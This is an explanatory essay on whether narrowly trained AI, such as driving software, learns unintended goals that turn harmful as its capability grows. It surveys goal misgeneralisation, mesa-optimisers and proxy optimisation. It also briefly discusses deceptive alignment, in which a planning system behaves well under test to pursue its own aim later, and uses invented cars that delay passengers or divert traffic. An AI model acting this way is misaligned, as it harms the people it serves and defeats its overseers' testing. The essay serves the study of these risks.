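# Whether an AI trained for a narrow task such as driving acquires unintended tastes that change its behaviour as it becomes more capable

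## What the question means and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. A central worry in the field is that a system that learns by training, instead of following hand-written rules, may end up with aims that nobody chose. Such a system can do its job well because it pursues the purpose of the job, or because it pursues something that merely accompanied that purpose in training. Some writers argue that an unintended aim does little harm while the system is weak but becomes dangerous once the system can do more.

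Driving is a convenient test case for this question because the task is narrow, most adults know what good driving looks like, and researchers have published a good deal about how they build driving software.

A car whose software learned to drive in a simulator now handles city traffic without trouble. It stops at red lights, keeps its lane and gets its passengers where they asked to go. The software may have come to steer toward safe arrival, a steady picture of the lane lines in its front camera, smooth motion, or a fixed gap behind the vehicle ahead. It may also steer toward nothing in particular and consist of thousands of small reflexes that add up to decent driving. In ordinary traffic, the car would behave the same way in each case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point about a barn-painting AI in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*,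 a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### How training shapes a driving network

A driving network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn camera images and other readings into steering and braking. Engineers start with weights that drive badly, let the network act, score the result, and use a method called gradient descent to nudge the weights in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this many times. The code they write by hand is the code that adjusts the weights, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Why does gradient descent matter?*. The driving ability is in the resulting weights, and nobody writes "arrive safely" into the network.

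In reinforcement learning, the score comes from a reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard definitions. A *policy*, π, is the trained rule that maps each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions: on this road at this speed, brake with probability 0.9 and coast with probability 0.1, say. A *reward* function, R(s, a, s′), gives a number to each step from a state s, through an action a, to the next state s′. Adding up the rewards over one drive τ gives its return,

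G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

and training looks for a policy with a high expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)].

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward, which is external to the policy, reinforces whatever computations led to it rather than giving the network a goal. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies it. In his example, an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, so training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as reaching the goal. Turner restricts the argument to the family of methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and he grants that a network can come to aim at reward itself. A network that understood its own training well enough might score at least as highly by doing so. The mechanism therefore does not determine what the car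 will aim at, or imply that the aim will be strange.

### Proxies, shifts and tastes

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not the reward captures it. In driving, it is hard to design a reward that does. Knox and colleagues list progress toward the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger comfort and effects on everyone outside the car, all of which must be combined into a single number. The Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), that people say they want "collision avoidance" from a self-driving car but have many other preferences, and that a car that puts safety above everything goes too slowly for them.

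A *proxy* is something that correlates with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. Designers can write a proxy into the reward, or a network can learn one even when the reward is correct. Many commonly cited results about unintended aims concern only proxies that designers wrote, so they provide little evidence about what a network learns on its own.

A proxy can stop matching the goal under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those that come later. A car trained on dry, sunny streets faces such a shift in its first winter. A system can also cause the shift through its own actions, for instance when drivers learn that they can cut in front of a very cautious car.

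A *taste*, or learned preference, is a trained tendency to steer toward some outcome that the designers did not set as the goal. The word does not imply feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" similarly in *Resources for Chapter 3*, where an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering toward certain outcomes and adapting when obstacles appear. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a less demanding definition, under which a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even if it has no inner representation of the goal or desire to reach it.

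Tastes can involve different degrees of planning. Yudkowsky and Soares's *The Road to Wanting* first describes a thermostat, which keeps a house within a range of temperatures but predicts nothing, and will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks. It also compares a driver who has memorised the turns of one route with a driver who has learned the street map and can plot new routes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reserves the phrase "planning towards internally-represented goals" for policies closer to the second driver, which choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to favoured outcomes. A car with a thermostat-like pull toward painted lines will stay between them but will not look for roads with better paint. The argument that tastes grow dangerous relies on the planning kind, because finding new ways to reach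 an outcome requires some ability to predict what leads to it.

### Three ways for a trained car to go wrong

*Reward misspecification* means that the reward differs from the intended goal. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of rewarding only good outcomes. One reward penalised changing lanes. Even a car that learned perfectly from it would have a reason to stay in its lane beside a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, when a careful driver would move over. These papers described research, not commercial cars, but the problem seems to be more general. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it.

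*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system trained with the right reward competently pursues something else in new conditions. As an invented example, suppose a car is rewarded only for arriving safely at the chosen address, and in every training drive the vehicle in front happens to be going the same way. The policy may learn to follow the vehicle in front. If that vehicle turns off toward a depot on a real road, the car will follow it to the wrong place while signalling, braking and giving way correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one of them, an agent playing the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level and often skipped the coin that earned its reward.

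In a *capability failure*, the same car drives badly without pursuing any particular goal. For example, when snow covers the lane lines, it weaves, brakes at shadows and stops across two lanes.

Telling the last two apart can be difficult. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two probabilities for the path τ that the policy takes in the new conditions. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if something optimising a reward had produced it, averaged over the rewards it might be optimising; p_dev(τ) is the probability if a mechanism with no goal had produced it, averaged over possible mechanisms. A policy counts as pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. They could calculate both in a small grid world. One natural way of calculating p_agt is intractable in practice, as they acknowledge, so anyone testing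 a system as complicated as a car will usually have to judge it by its behaviour. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must still be able to do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring that ability out. The car that follows others to the depot probably meets this condition, but the car in the snow probably does not.

The distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal matters because improvement affects them differently. Ngo and colleagues imagine a planner with two learned parts, one that predicts where each action leads and one that rates the predicted outcomes. Better prediction should fix much of the incompetence. But if the ratings are biased, better prediction can make matters worse, because the system plans more skilfully toward the wrong outcome. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that incompetence risks only accidents,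 while a capable system with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Accidents can be serious when the system is driving a car at motorway speed, but their point that skill can make a wrong goal more dangerous still holds.

### What "more capable" can mean

Capability is what a system can bring about, and it can grow in several ways that have little to do with one another. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied four things in simulated tasks that included road traffic:

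- the size of the network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the task;
- the length of training;
- the precision of control, which in the traffic task meant rounding the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps;
- the quality of observation, which they tested in a simulated epidemic by changing how many people get tested.

They treat all four as ways to enlarge the set of policies that training can effectively search, but caution that a larger network does not always make a more capable agent.

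None of these changes lets a car do a new kind of thing. A car could also become more capable by gaining a wider range of skills and options. If a car with a taste for smooth, uninterrupted motion controls only its wheel and pedals, it can satisfy that taste only by driving gently, which passengers like. If it can also choose its own routes, it may avoid the city centre. If it can turn down bookings or send requests to the traffic-light system, it can keep moving in ways that disadvantage its passengers and other road users. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of growth in mind when they ask how an AI would act where it is smarter or "can take more control over its own inputs". The argument about tastes depends mainly on this broader growth, but most experiments vary network size, training time or precision, which are far easier to adjust.

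The experiments are still relevant, because a bigger network can discover a tactic that was always available to a smaller one, and in that limited sense it gains an option. How far such results apply to a system with new powers needs a separate argument in each case.

### How engineers make driving software

The traditional design divides the work into hand-written modules for perceiving the road, planning a path and controlling the vehicle. Some modules may contain trained networks, typically for perception, but people write down what the planner should optimise. This leaves the planner little room to acquire tastes of its own, and any mistakes in its objective are mistakes of specification. The difficulties of reward design also apply to the objectives of modular systems, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

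End-to-end systems, which use learned networks to turn sensor readings into driving decisions, leave more room for unintended tastes to develop. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent ways to train these systems.

Imitation learning trains the network to copy recorded human driving. It uses no reward, so arguments about what reward reinforces do not apply to it directly, but the network can still learn to rely on a cue that only accompanied what the human drivers did. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, describe a decisive shift toward end-to-end models and report that copying human logs remains the dominant way to train them. The known weakness of imitation learning is a capability failure. The logs cover few situations outside normal driving, so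 small errors carry the car into situations the network was not trained on, where it makes larger errors.

The remaining method is reinforcement learning in simulation, where the car meets the consequences of its own actions. Rowe and colleagues use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive every vehicle in the scene. Their reward for each car is a weighted sum, R = Σⱼ cⱼRʲ, of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and so on. They draw new weights for each car at the start of every episode and show them to the policy, so that one network can drive cautiously or aggressively on request. (An aggressive setting is not a taste in the present sense, because the designers put it there.)

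They then train a second network, which sees images, to match the first. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator, it scored 38.5, against 38.1 for the best planner in the comparison that had learned from human drives. Because the second network imitates one trained by reinforcement learning, a flaw in the reward could affect its behaviour even though it never received any reward itself.

### The four claims

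For the argument about tastes to hold for a car, or for any other narrow system, four things have to be true.

1. **The network learns a proxy.** It comes to steer toward something other than the intended goal, and it does so by itself. A reward that asks for the wrong thing does not count as evidence here.
2. **The proxy persists as capability grows.** Longer or more varied training could instead correct it.
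3. **Greater capability makes the proxy diverge from the intended goal.** A taste for smooth motion and a wish for comfortable passengers might go on agreeing however good the driver gets.
4. **The divergence is dangerous and not merely a nuisance.** A car that prefers freshly painted roads may cost its passengers ten minutes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make and can still be reliable enough to use, and he thinks AIs with alien motivations might turn out similar. He also thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances of power over people.

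## The argument that good behaviour in training leaves motives open

The usual case for expecting unintended tastes starts from the fact that training scores a system's behaviour, which could come from many different motives. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that paints barns. It might paint a barn because it likes bright colours, approving looks from the barn's owner, or moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, and they think a jumble of many such preferences is most likely. They treat the visible behaviour as a balance among many inner pushes and pulls, which also depends on the system's intelligence and surroundings. They expect that balance to change in a smarter system, or one with more control over its surroundings, so that quirks that were rare in training become prominent.

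The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares neither lay out their premises cleanly nor offer a theory that data could refute. The barn painter is indeed only an illustration, but one can write the reasoning behind it as five premises:

1. Training adjusts a network according to its behaviour in the situations that training covers.
2. In those situations, several different motives would produce the same good behaviour.
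3. Nothing else about training reliably favours the intended motive over the others.
4. The motives disagree about some options that the system lacks, or fails to notice, while it is weak.
5. A more capable system gains those options and becomes better at choosing among them.

If all five hold, a system can behave well throughout training and badly afterwards without any change in its motives. Few people dispute that training works on behaviour, or that several motives can fit the same behaviour. Most disagreement is over whether training favours the intended motive anyway. Whether the motives lead to different behaviour once the system has new options depends on the particular system and the powers it gains.

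### Networks that search for themselves

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They ask what happens when a trained network is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Its internal objective is the mesa-objective, O_mesa, and the criterion that training applies is the base objective, O_base. Assuming that the network plans perfectly, they describe training like this:

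θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The right-hand part describes a network with weights θ, which follows the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. The left-hand part describes training, which searches for the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. O_mesa affects the left-hand part only through the policy it produces, so training does not act directly on the network's objective.

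Scott Alexander retells this argument with a fruit-picking robot in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The trainers reinforce the robot whenever strawberries end up in a metal bucket. They train it only on a sunny day, and it learns to throw strawberries toward the gleam of the metal. In the evening, a streetlight is the brightest thing nearby, so the robot throws the strawberries at that instead. The trainers then vary the lighting until the robot fills the bucket at any hour. Even after this training, the robot tries to pick a man's big red nose when he walks onto the field.

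A night-time test would expose a robot that only has reflexes, and its trainers could correct it. Alexander contrasts this robot with one that plans far ahead and can predict that a misplaced strawberry will lead to retraining. That robot would fill the bucket during the test, because doing so leads to more strawberries near lights later. Besides a taste for light, it would need a model of its own training and a goal that extends beyond the present session, and it is hard to see how a network trained only on roads or strawberry fields would acquire either.

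Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots to show several ways a wrong objective can look right. One robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It keeps the house clean until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works well until it finds that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. They call both cases *proxy alignment*. In the training environment, the robot's objective and the base objective share a cause, so whatever the robot does to raise its own objective also raises the base objective.

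The remaining cleaning robot in *Risks from Learned Optimization* tries to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and it stops cleaning when its understanding of the world improves. The paper's term for this is *suboptimality alignment*. It is the clearest case of a motive that is harmless only while the system is weak, because the robot can go wrong just by reasoning better about the room it is already in, without the new opportunity that the sweeping robot needs.

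All of these are thought experiments. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that the conditions under which training finds such networks were very poorly understood. They also give a reason to expect fewer of them in narrow tasks. In their toy model, an environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy, and training can spend P bits of optimisation in total. Building a network that performs x bits of search for itself, on the spot, costs f(x). Training spreads what is left over the N situations, so that each one receives

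(P − f(x))/N + x.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" models how training divides its effort between tuning a network's behaviour directly and building a network that searches for good actions itself. Let f(x) be the effort needed to build a network that does x bits of search, and N the number of kinds of situation it faces. If each extra bit takes more effort than the last, the best amount of search is where f′(x) = N, so more varied environments favour more search. Lane-keeping on a motorway should therefore favour reflexes, and driving in a crowded city should favour planning. City driving also involves predicting people, which the paper lists as another thing that might encourage a network to learn search.

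### Two reward functions that training cannot separate

The claim that training leaves motives open has a simple formal version. Let D be the set of situations that occur in training, and let A(s) be the options open to the system in situation s. Suppose that two reward functions, R and R′, rank those options alike:

For every state s in D, R and R′ rank the actions in A(s) in the same order, with the same ties.

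A system that always chooses the best option by R and one that always chooses the best by R′ will then act identically in training, provided they break ties the same way. They earn the same score whether the designers compute it with R or R′, so more training on D cannot separate them by score. Outside D, or once A(s) includes more options, R and R′ can differ by any amount.

A planner that averages over uncertain outcomes responds to how much better one outcome is than another, as well as to which is better. R and R′ must then match more closely to produce the same behaviour in training. It is enough that R′ = cR + d on the training outcomes, for some positive number c and any number d.

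The agent in Turner's example, whose goal was the only red object around, is a simple case that designers can fix by sometimes changing the goal's colour in training. A subtler example from Hubinger and colleagues involves a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, in a world with no other way to light the lamp. If the reward depends on the lamp, the delay between the press and the reward is enough to infer that the lamp is what counts. But a network that maximises presses and one that maximises light both press the button as often as they can, and because training selects networks by their output, it cannot use the delay to tell them apart.

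Ngo and colleagues point out that a network might aim at the feedback mechanism, for example at the number that a supervisor records. This goal is especially hard to remove by adding training situations, because the number is the reward in every one of them. The system would behave differently from one that aims at the task only if it found a way to change the number without doing the task.

Motives that score equally in training are not necessarily equally likely to result from it. Gradient descent begins from particular weights and moves in small steps, so it can reach some networks far more easily than others. Many training methods also penalise large weights, which favours some internal arrangements over others, although Hubinger and colleagues call such selection very coarse. Under the formal argument, whether training produces R or R′ depends on these biases.

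### Why a proxy might come first

There are several reasons to think that the biases sometimes favour a proxy. The simplest, from Alexander, is that gradient descent has no representation of the intended goal, so the first objective it finds that works passably is likely to stay, and there is no good reason to expect that objective to be the intended one.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from the order in which parts of a network develop. Gradient descent improves each part given the state of the others, so parts that depend on little else tend to appear early. A planner that pursues a proxy has to model how its actions affect the proxy, while one that pursues the base objective through the same proxy must also model how the proxy affects the objective. They conclude that a network may first become competent at pursuing proxies and possibly become better aligned later. This supports the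 claim that networks learn proxies, but it also suggests that longer training could correct them.

A proxy can also save computation. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out from first principles that a stubbed toe slightly lowers their chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. The more complicated the environment, the more computation a ready-made proxy saves, and the more proxies there are to choose from. The saving is worthwhile only if the proxy tracks the objective fairly reliably in training.

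Simplicity may also matter, because neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data, and an objective that refers directly to sensor readings may take less room to store than one that refers to something remote. A proxy can also change from moment to moment, whereas a car arrives only once per trip. A network that has to judge a turn long before the journey ends can use any quantity that it can measure now and that predicts the final score.

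None of this makes a proxy inevitable. Ngo and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that networks are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. When the reward is correct, the intended goal correlates with it perfectly, so a proxy can at best correlate equally well. Many proxies that do so on a few tasks stop doing so when training covers a wider range. Ngo and colleagues still expect some to remain equally well correlated. Their example is acquiring resources, which helps with so many tasks that training might reinforce it almost everywhere.

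### A car with a taste for quiet roads

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose the designers of a self-driving car reward it correctly for good trips, but it has acquired a taste for quiet roads. The table gives each option a true value, which reflects everything the passengers and the public care about, and a quietness score, which the car uses to choose between the options.

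| Option | Who has it | True value | Quietness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Take a quiet street | Car in training | 10 | 9 |
| Take the main road | Car in training | 7 | 6 |
| Join a traffic jam | Car in training | 3 | 2 |
| Wait until 3 a.m. | More capable car | 0 | 10 |
| Divert other traffic | More capable car | −50 | 12 |

In training, the quiet street scores highest in both columns, the main road second and the jam lowest. Quietness equals the true value minus one for all three options, so even gambles between the options would rank the same in both columns, and no test drive with these options could reveal the taste.

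If the car can also decide when to leave, the quiet street still has the highest true value, at 10. But waiting until 3 a.m. scores higher for quietness, by 10 to 9, so the car waits and the passengers miss their dinner. If the car can also influence traffic signals or other vehicles' navigation, it diverts the other traffic, which scores 12 for quietness and −50 in true value. The car's behaviour changes because it has more options, even though its taste stays the same.

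This result depends on the numbers in the example. If the more capable car had gained access to a new bypass worth 12 in true value and 11 in quietness, the bypass would have scored highest in both columns, and the extra capability would have helped everyone. The designers could also expose the taste before release by letting the car choose its departure time during training. It would then score 0 where a car with the intended goal scored 10, and gradient descent could act on that gap.

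The car's behaviour also depends on whether quietness is its only goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mixture of drives, and a mixture can include the intended goal. Suppose the car gives weight w to true value and 1 − w to quietness. The quiet street then scores 9 + w, waiting scores 10 − 10w, and diverting traffic scores 12 − 62w. The car takes the quiet street when w is above 1/11, waits when w is between 1/26 and 1/11, and diverts traffic only when w is below 1/26. Giving the intended goal a tenth of the weight is enough to keep this car well behaved, because diverting traffic scores so badly on true value.

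That comfort depends on the car valuing the new options correctly. Ngo and colleagues doubt that a learned good goal would be so accurate. In their example, a system has learned to make money and to be honest, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it searches through many novel strategies for making money, it will probably find some that meet its standard of honesty but not ours. Similarly, the car learned to estimate true value from streets and jams, so it may never have learned that rerouting strangers is worth −50.

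### Better prediction and a wrong goal

A car can also get worse without gaining any new options if it is the kind of planner Ngo and colleagues imagine, with improving predictions and biased ratings. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, has the two learned parts such a planner needs. It generates many possible action sequences, uses a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), to predict where each would lead, and adds up the rewards that a second model, p(rₜ | sₜ), assigns to the predicted states.

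Suppose the quiet-roads car could always have diverted other traffic, but its transition model wrongly predicts that the diverted drivers will be back within minutes. The car therefore scores that plan 4 for quietness and takes the quiet street, which scores 9. An engineer then improves the transition model, which makes the car better at merging, braking and predicting cyclists. The improved model also gives the diversion its correct score of 12, so the car diverts traffic, which is the worst choice available. The car's earlier good behaviour was an example of suboptimality alignment, because it depended on the model's error.

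Ngo and colleagues argue that understanding a goal is different from having it, so a car clever enough to predict all this could understand what its designers wanted and still have other goals. Gradient descent sets the network's goals by selecting for low loss and whatever the network's biases favour. Being able to describe its designers' wishes perfectly would not in itself give the network a reason to adopt them.

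### When optimising a proxy must end badly

An invented table cannot show how common such divergence is, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about when it is certain. The paper describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility, U, is continuous and rises with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A robot receives a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it increases this proxy as far as the constraint allows.

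The theorem needs two more conditions. First, for any utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any such proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

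Another invented example shows how this works. Let a be the quietness of a trip and b everything else that matters about it. Let U = a + b, and let the constraint be eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2. The best possible state is a = b = 0, where U = 0. A car that maximises a alone will lower b to raise a, but a can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however far b falls. If b can drop no lower than −1, the car ends with U at about −0.5. If b can drop to −10, U ends at about −9.3, for a further gain in quietness of only 0.2. The lower limit on b plausibly depends on the car's capability. A car that can only steer and brake cannot make the rest of the world much worse for the sake of quiet, while one that controls traffic signals can do more harm.

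The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being for small gains in revenue and engagement. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose. This matches the argument about tastes, in which weak optimisation of a proxy does some good and strong optimisation undoes it.

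Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the robot can hold the ignored attributes fixed, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility rises. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals with one based on the attributes that matter most at the time. If the robot wastes nothing, each replacement brings some further improvement.

Their robot's proxy comes from its designers, so the theorem concerns reward misspecification and does not show whether a network acquires a taste by itself. Applying it to a learned taste requires two substantial assumptions, that the network pursues the taste as single-mindedly as the robot pursues its instructions and that the taste ignores something people value. But the remedies are harder to apply to a learned taste. Designers know what a proxy they wrote leaves out and can rewrite it, but they may not know that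 a learned taste exists, and can change it only by training the network further.

### From possible to likely

So far the argument shows that a bad motive is compatible with good training behaviour. People often go further and argue that a bad motive is likely, by counting the possible motives. They argue that many motives would look good in training and the designers would approve of only a few of them, so training will probably produce one of the others.

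Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute this step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They are responding to a claim about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to be well behaved in order to gain power later, but the form of reasoning is the same. They apply parallel reasoning to a network that learns to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 worked problems, and reach a false conclusion. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so nearly every possible table of answers that fits the 992 problems gets most of the other problems wrong. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalise.

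Gradient descent ends at a good solution even though many bad ones are within reach. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These scored almost perfectly on the training data but less than 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5% on new data.

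This is strong evidence against treating all the networks that fit the training data as equally likely. It is weaker evidence against unintended tastes, because a network with such a taste would also score well on new data similar to its training data. The quiet-roads car, for example, would pass a test on a thousand unseen streets. A test in which quiet and good service conflict would reveal its taste, but ordinary test sets are seldom designed to include such conflicts. However, Belrose and Pope also cite findings that training performance predicts test performance even when the test data look fairly different from the training data, which is stronger evidence against unintended tastes.

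Replies beneath the essay, some of them drawing on arguments by Hubinger, object that it should count settings of a network's weights instead of tables of answers. A simple function leaves many of the weights free to take any value, so far more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise. On this view counting is sound and still favours unintended goals, since many of those are simple. A sceptical commenter asks what counting adds once simplicity determines how likely each possibility is. The same commenter notes that Langosco and colleagues stopped their agent from skipping the coin by moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels, although countless odd goals still fitted the new data.

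The sceptic does not think this settles the matter, because the simplest goal that fits may still be the wrong one. "Simple" is also hard to define. Carlsmith finds that discussions are often problematically vague about which notion of simplicity they mean and how training selects for it. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm. Nobody knows whether "prefer quiet roads" has a shorter encoding than "give people good trips" in the weights of a driving network that already has to represent pedestrians, comfort and the route.

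*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the difficulty to Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle in probability. The puzzle concerns a chord drawn at random across a circle that contains an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord. In the same way, the share of goals that are harmless depends on how one lays out the space of goals.

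A reader of that post answers that harmless goals would take up a tiny share of almost any such space, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author replies that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet selection produced legs easily. Training is also a selection process, and its designers are trying to get a particular result. The author still allows that counting goals provides some evidence, though less the further the count is from how engineers really train networks. That seems right. If we knew only that a car drove well, the number of motives that could explain its driving would be a reason for doubt, but facts about its training should quickly come to matter more.

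On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A car could therefore acquire a taste for quiet, but only if it had some tendency to respond to quietness and that tendency helped produce rewarded driving. Most of the other motives a philosopher could list would not meet these conditions. The account therefore suggests that training does not choose among all the reward functions that fit the data, and that their number is a poor guide to how likely an unintended taste is.

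Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a goal in the sense the argument requires. They hold that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour, and that a network mostly learns a collection of habits that different contexts trigger. They discuss the philosophical puzzle of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, and answer that there is no fact of the matter, because evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is convincing for a frog in a pond, but the argument about tastes concerns systems whose likely situations change as they become more capable, and then it makes a practical difference whether the system has learned to respond to flies or to dots.

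Even a network with an explicit inner score might not pursue it cleverly. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose N plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. As N grows, they expect the planner to settle on absurd plans that happen to score well, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They do not expect it to blackmail the administrators, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such a plan an extreme score. If the quiet-roads car is like this, a more powerful search may lead it to park facing a blank wall, where its sensors register no traffic. This would strand its passengers but leave other drivers unaffected. To divert traffic, the car would need a taste for roads that are actually empty, and a model of the city good enough to show how to empty them.

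## The analogy with human evolution

The cleaning robots and the quiet-roads car are invented, but people who expect trained systems to acquire unintended tastes usually cite a real example, human evolution. Natural selection spreads genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure this by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies in the relatives an animal helps as well as in its own offspring. Yet natural selection produced people who like sugar, company and play, and who rarely think about their genes. If selecting for one thing produced minds that want other things, gradient descent might do the same.

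### Squirrels and sweet food

Yudkowsky and Soares start with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on their book's website. Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived the winter a little more often, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. A squirrel does not know that hoarding helps to spread its genes, and plausibly does not even know that it provides food later. To store nuts as part of a plan to survive and mate in spring, a squirrel would need to understand winter, eating and mating, and how they connect. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain capable of such planning.

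Yudkowsky and Soares explain the human liking for sweet food in the same way. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition. It was far easier for genes to connect a sugar detector on the tongue to an existing reward system than to build in a concept of healthy food and connect that. Sweet food was nutritious in their environment, so liking it helped them eat well and reproduce. Then people invented new foods, and the tastiest ones available were bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, despite their cravings.

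This explanation depends on timing, because the proxy developed before the better concept was available. A driving network that starts from random weights is similar, since it has to stay on the road before it can represent a passenger or a destination. A language model is different, because it has been trained on a great deal of text about what people value before anyone fine-tunes it to be helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem would remain even without squirrel-like instincts, because several motives fit the same training data. Their example is chatbots that flatter their users, but they also say that training often reinforced flattery, so the example is partly one of reward misspecification.

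The website of *If Anyone Builds It* adds that sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, and that hardly anyone sought it. It also reports an informal online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to arrange for a million children to be born next year, each with one of your chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, about 51.1% accepted. At a price of $10,000, acceptance fell to 30%. In a similar poll, 57% of respondents said yes to having a thousand children they would never know.

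They equate the million chromosomes with 21,739 children by dividing by the 46 chromosomes a person has. A parent passes on only 23 to each child, so the equivalent is about 43,478 children, which makes the refusals even more striking. But they warn against taking the polls too seriously. Some people may have refused because the superbeing was shady, others may have accepted out of altruism, and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers do not represent the population. The sperm banks are probably better evidence, because they show what people do when the offer is real.

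### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, draws a larger conclusion from the same history, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He claims that a system's skills will keep working in situations far from its training, while its good behaviour will not. He expects that some AI will eventually become good at fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats, much as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects the system's alignment to fail at the same time.

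He infers from evolution that ability can increase abruptly. Natural selection worked continuously, but humans appeared and soon outdid other animals by a wide margin in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He also infers that motives will not change to match what selection favoured, even when ability increases. Apes could not reason about genetic fitness, so such reasoning could not have been why they ate or mated. When humans became capable of it, they kept enjoying good food and invented condoms rather than adopting fitness as their goal.

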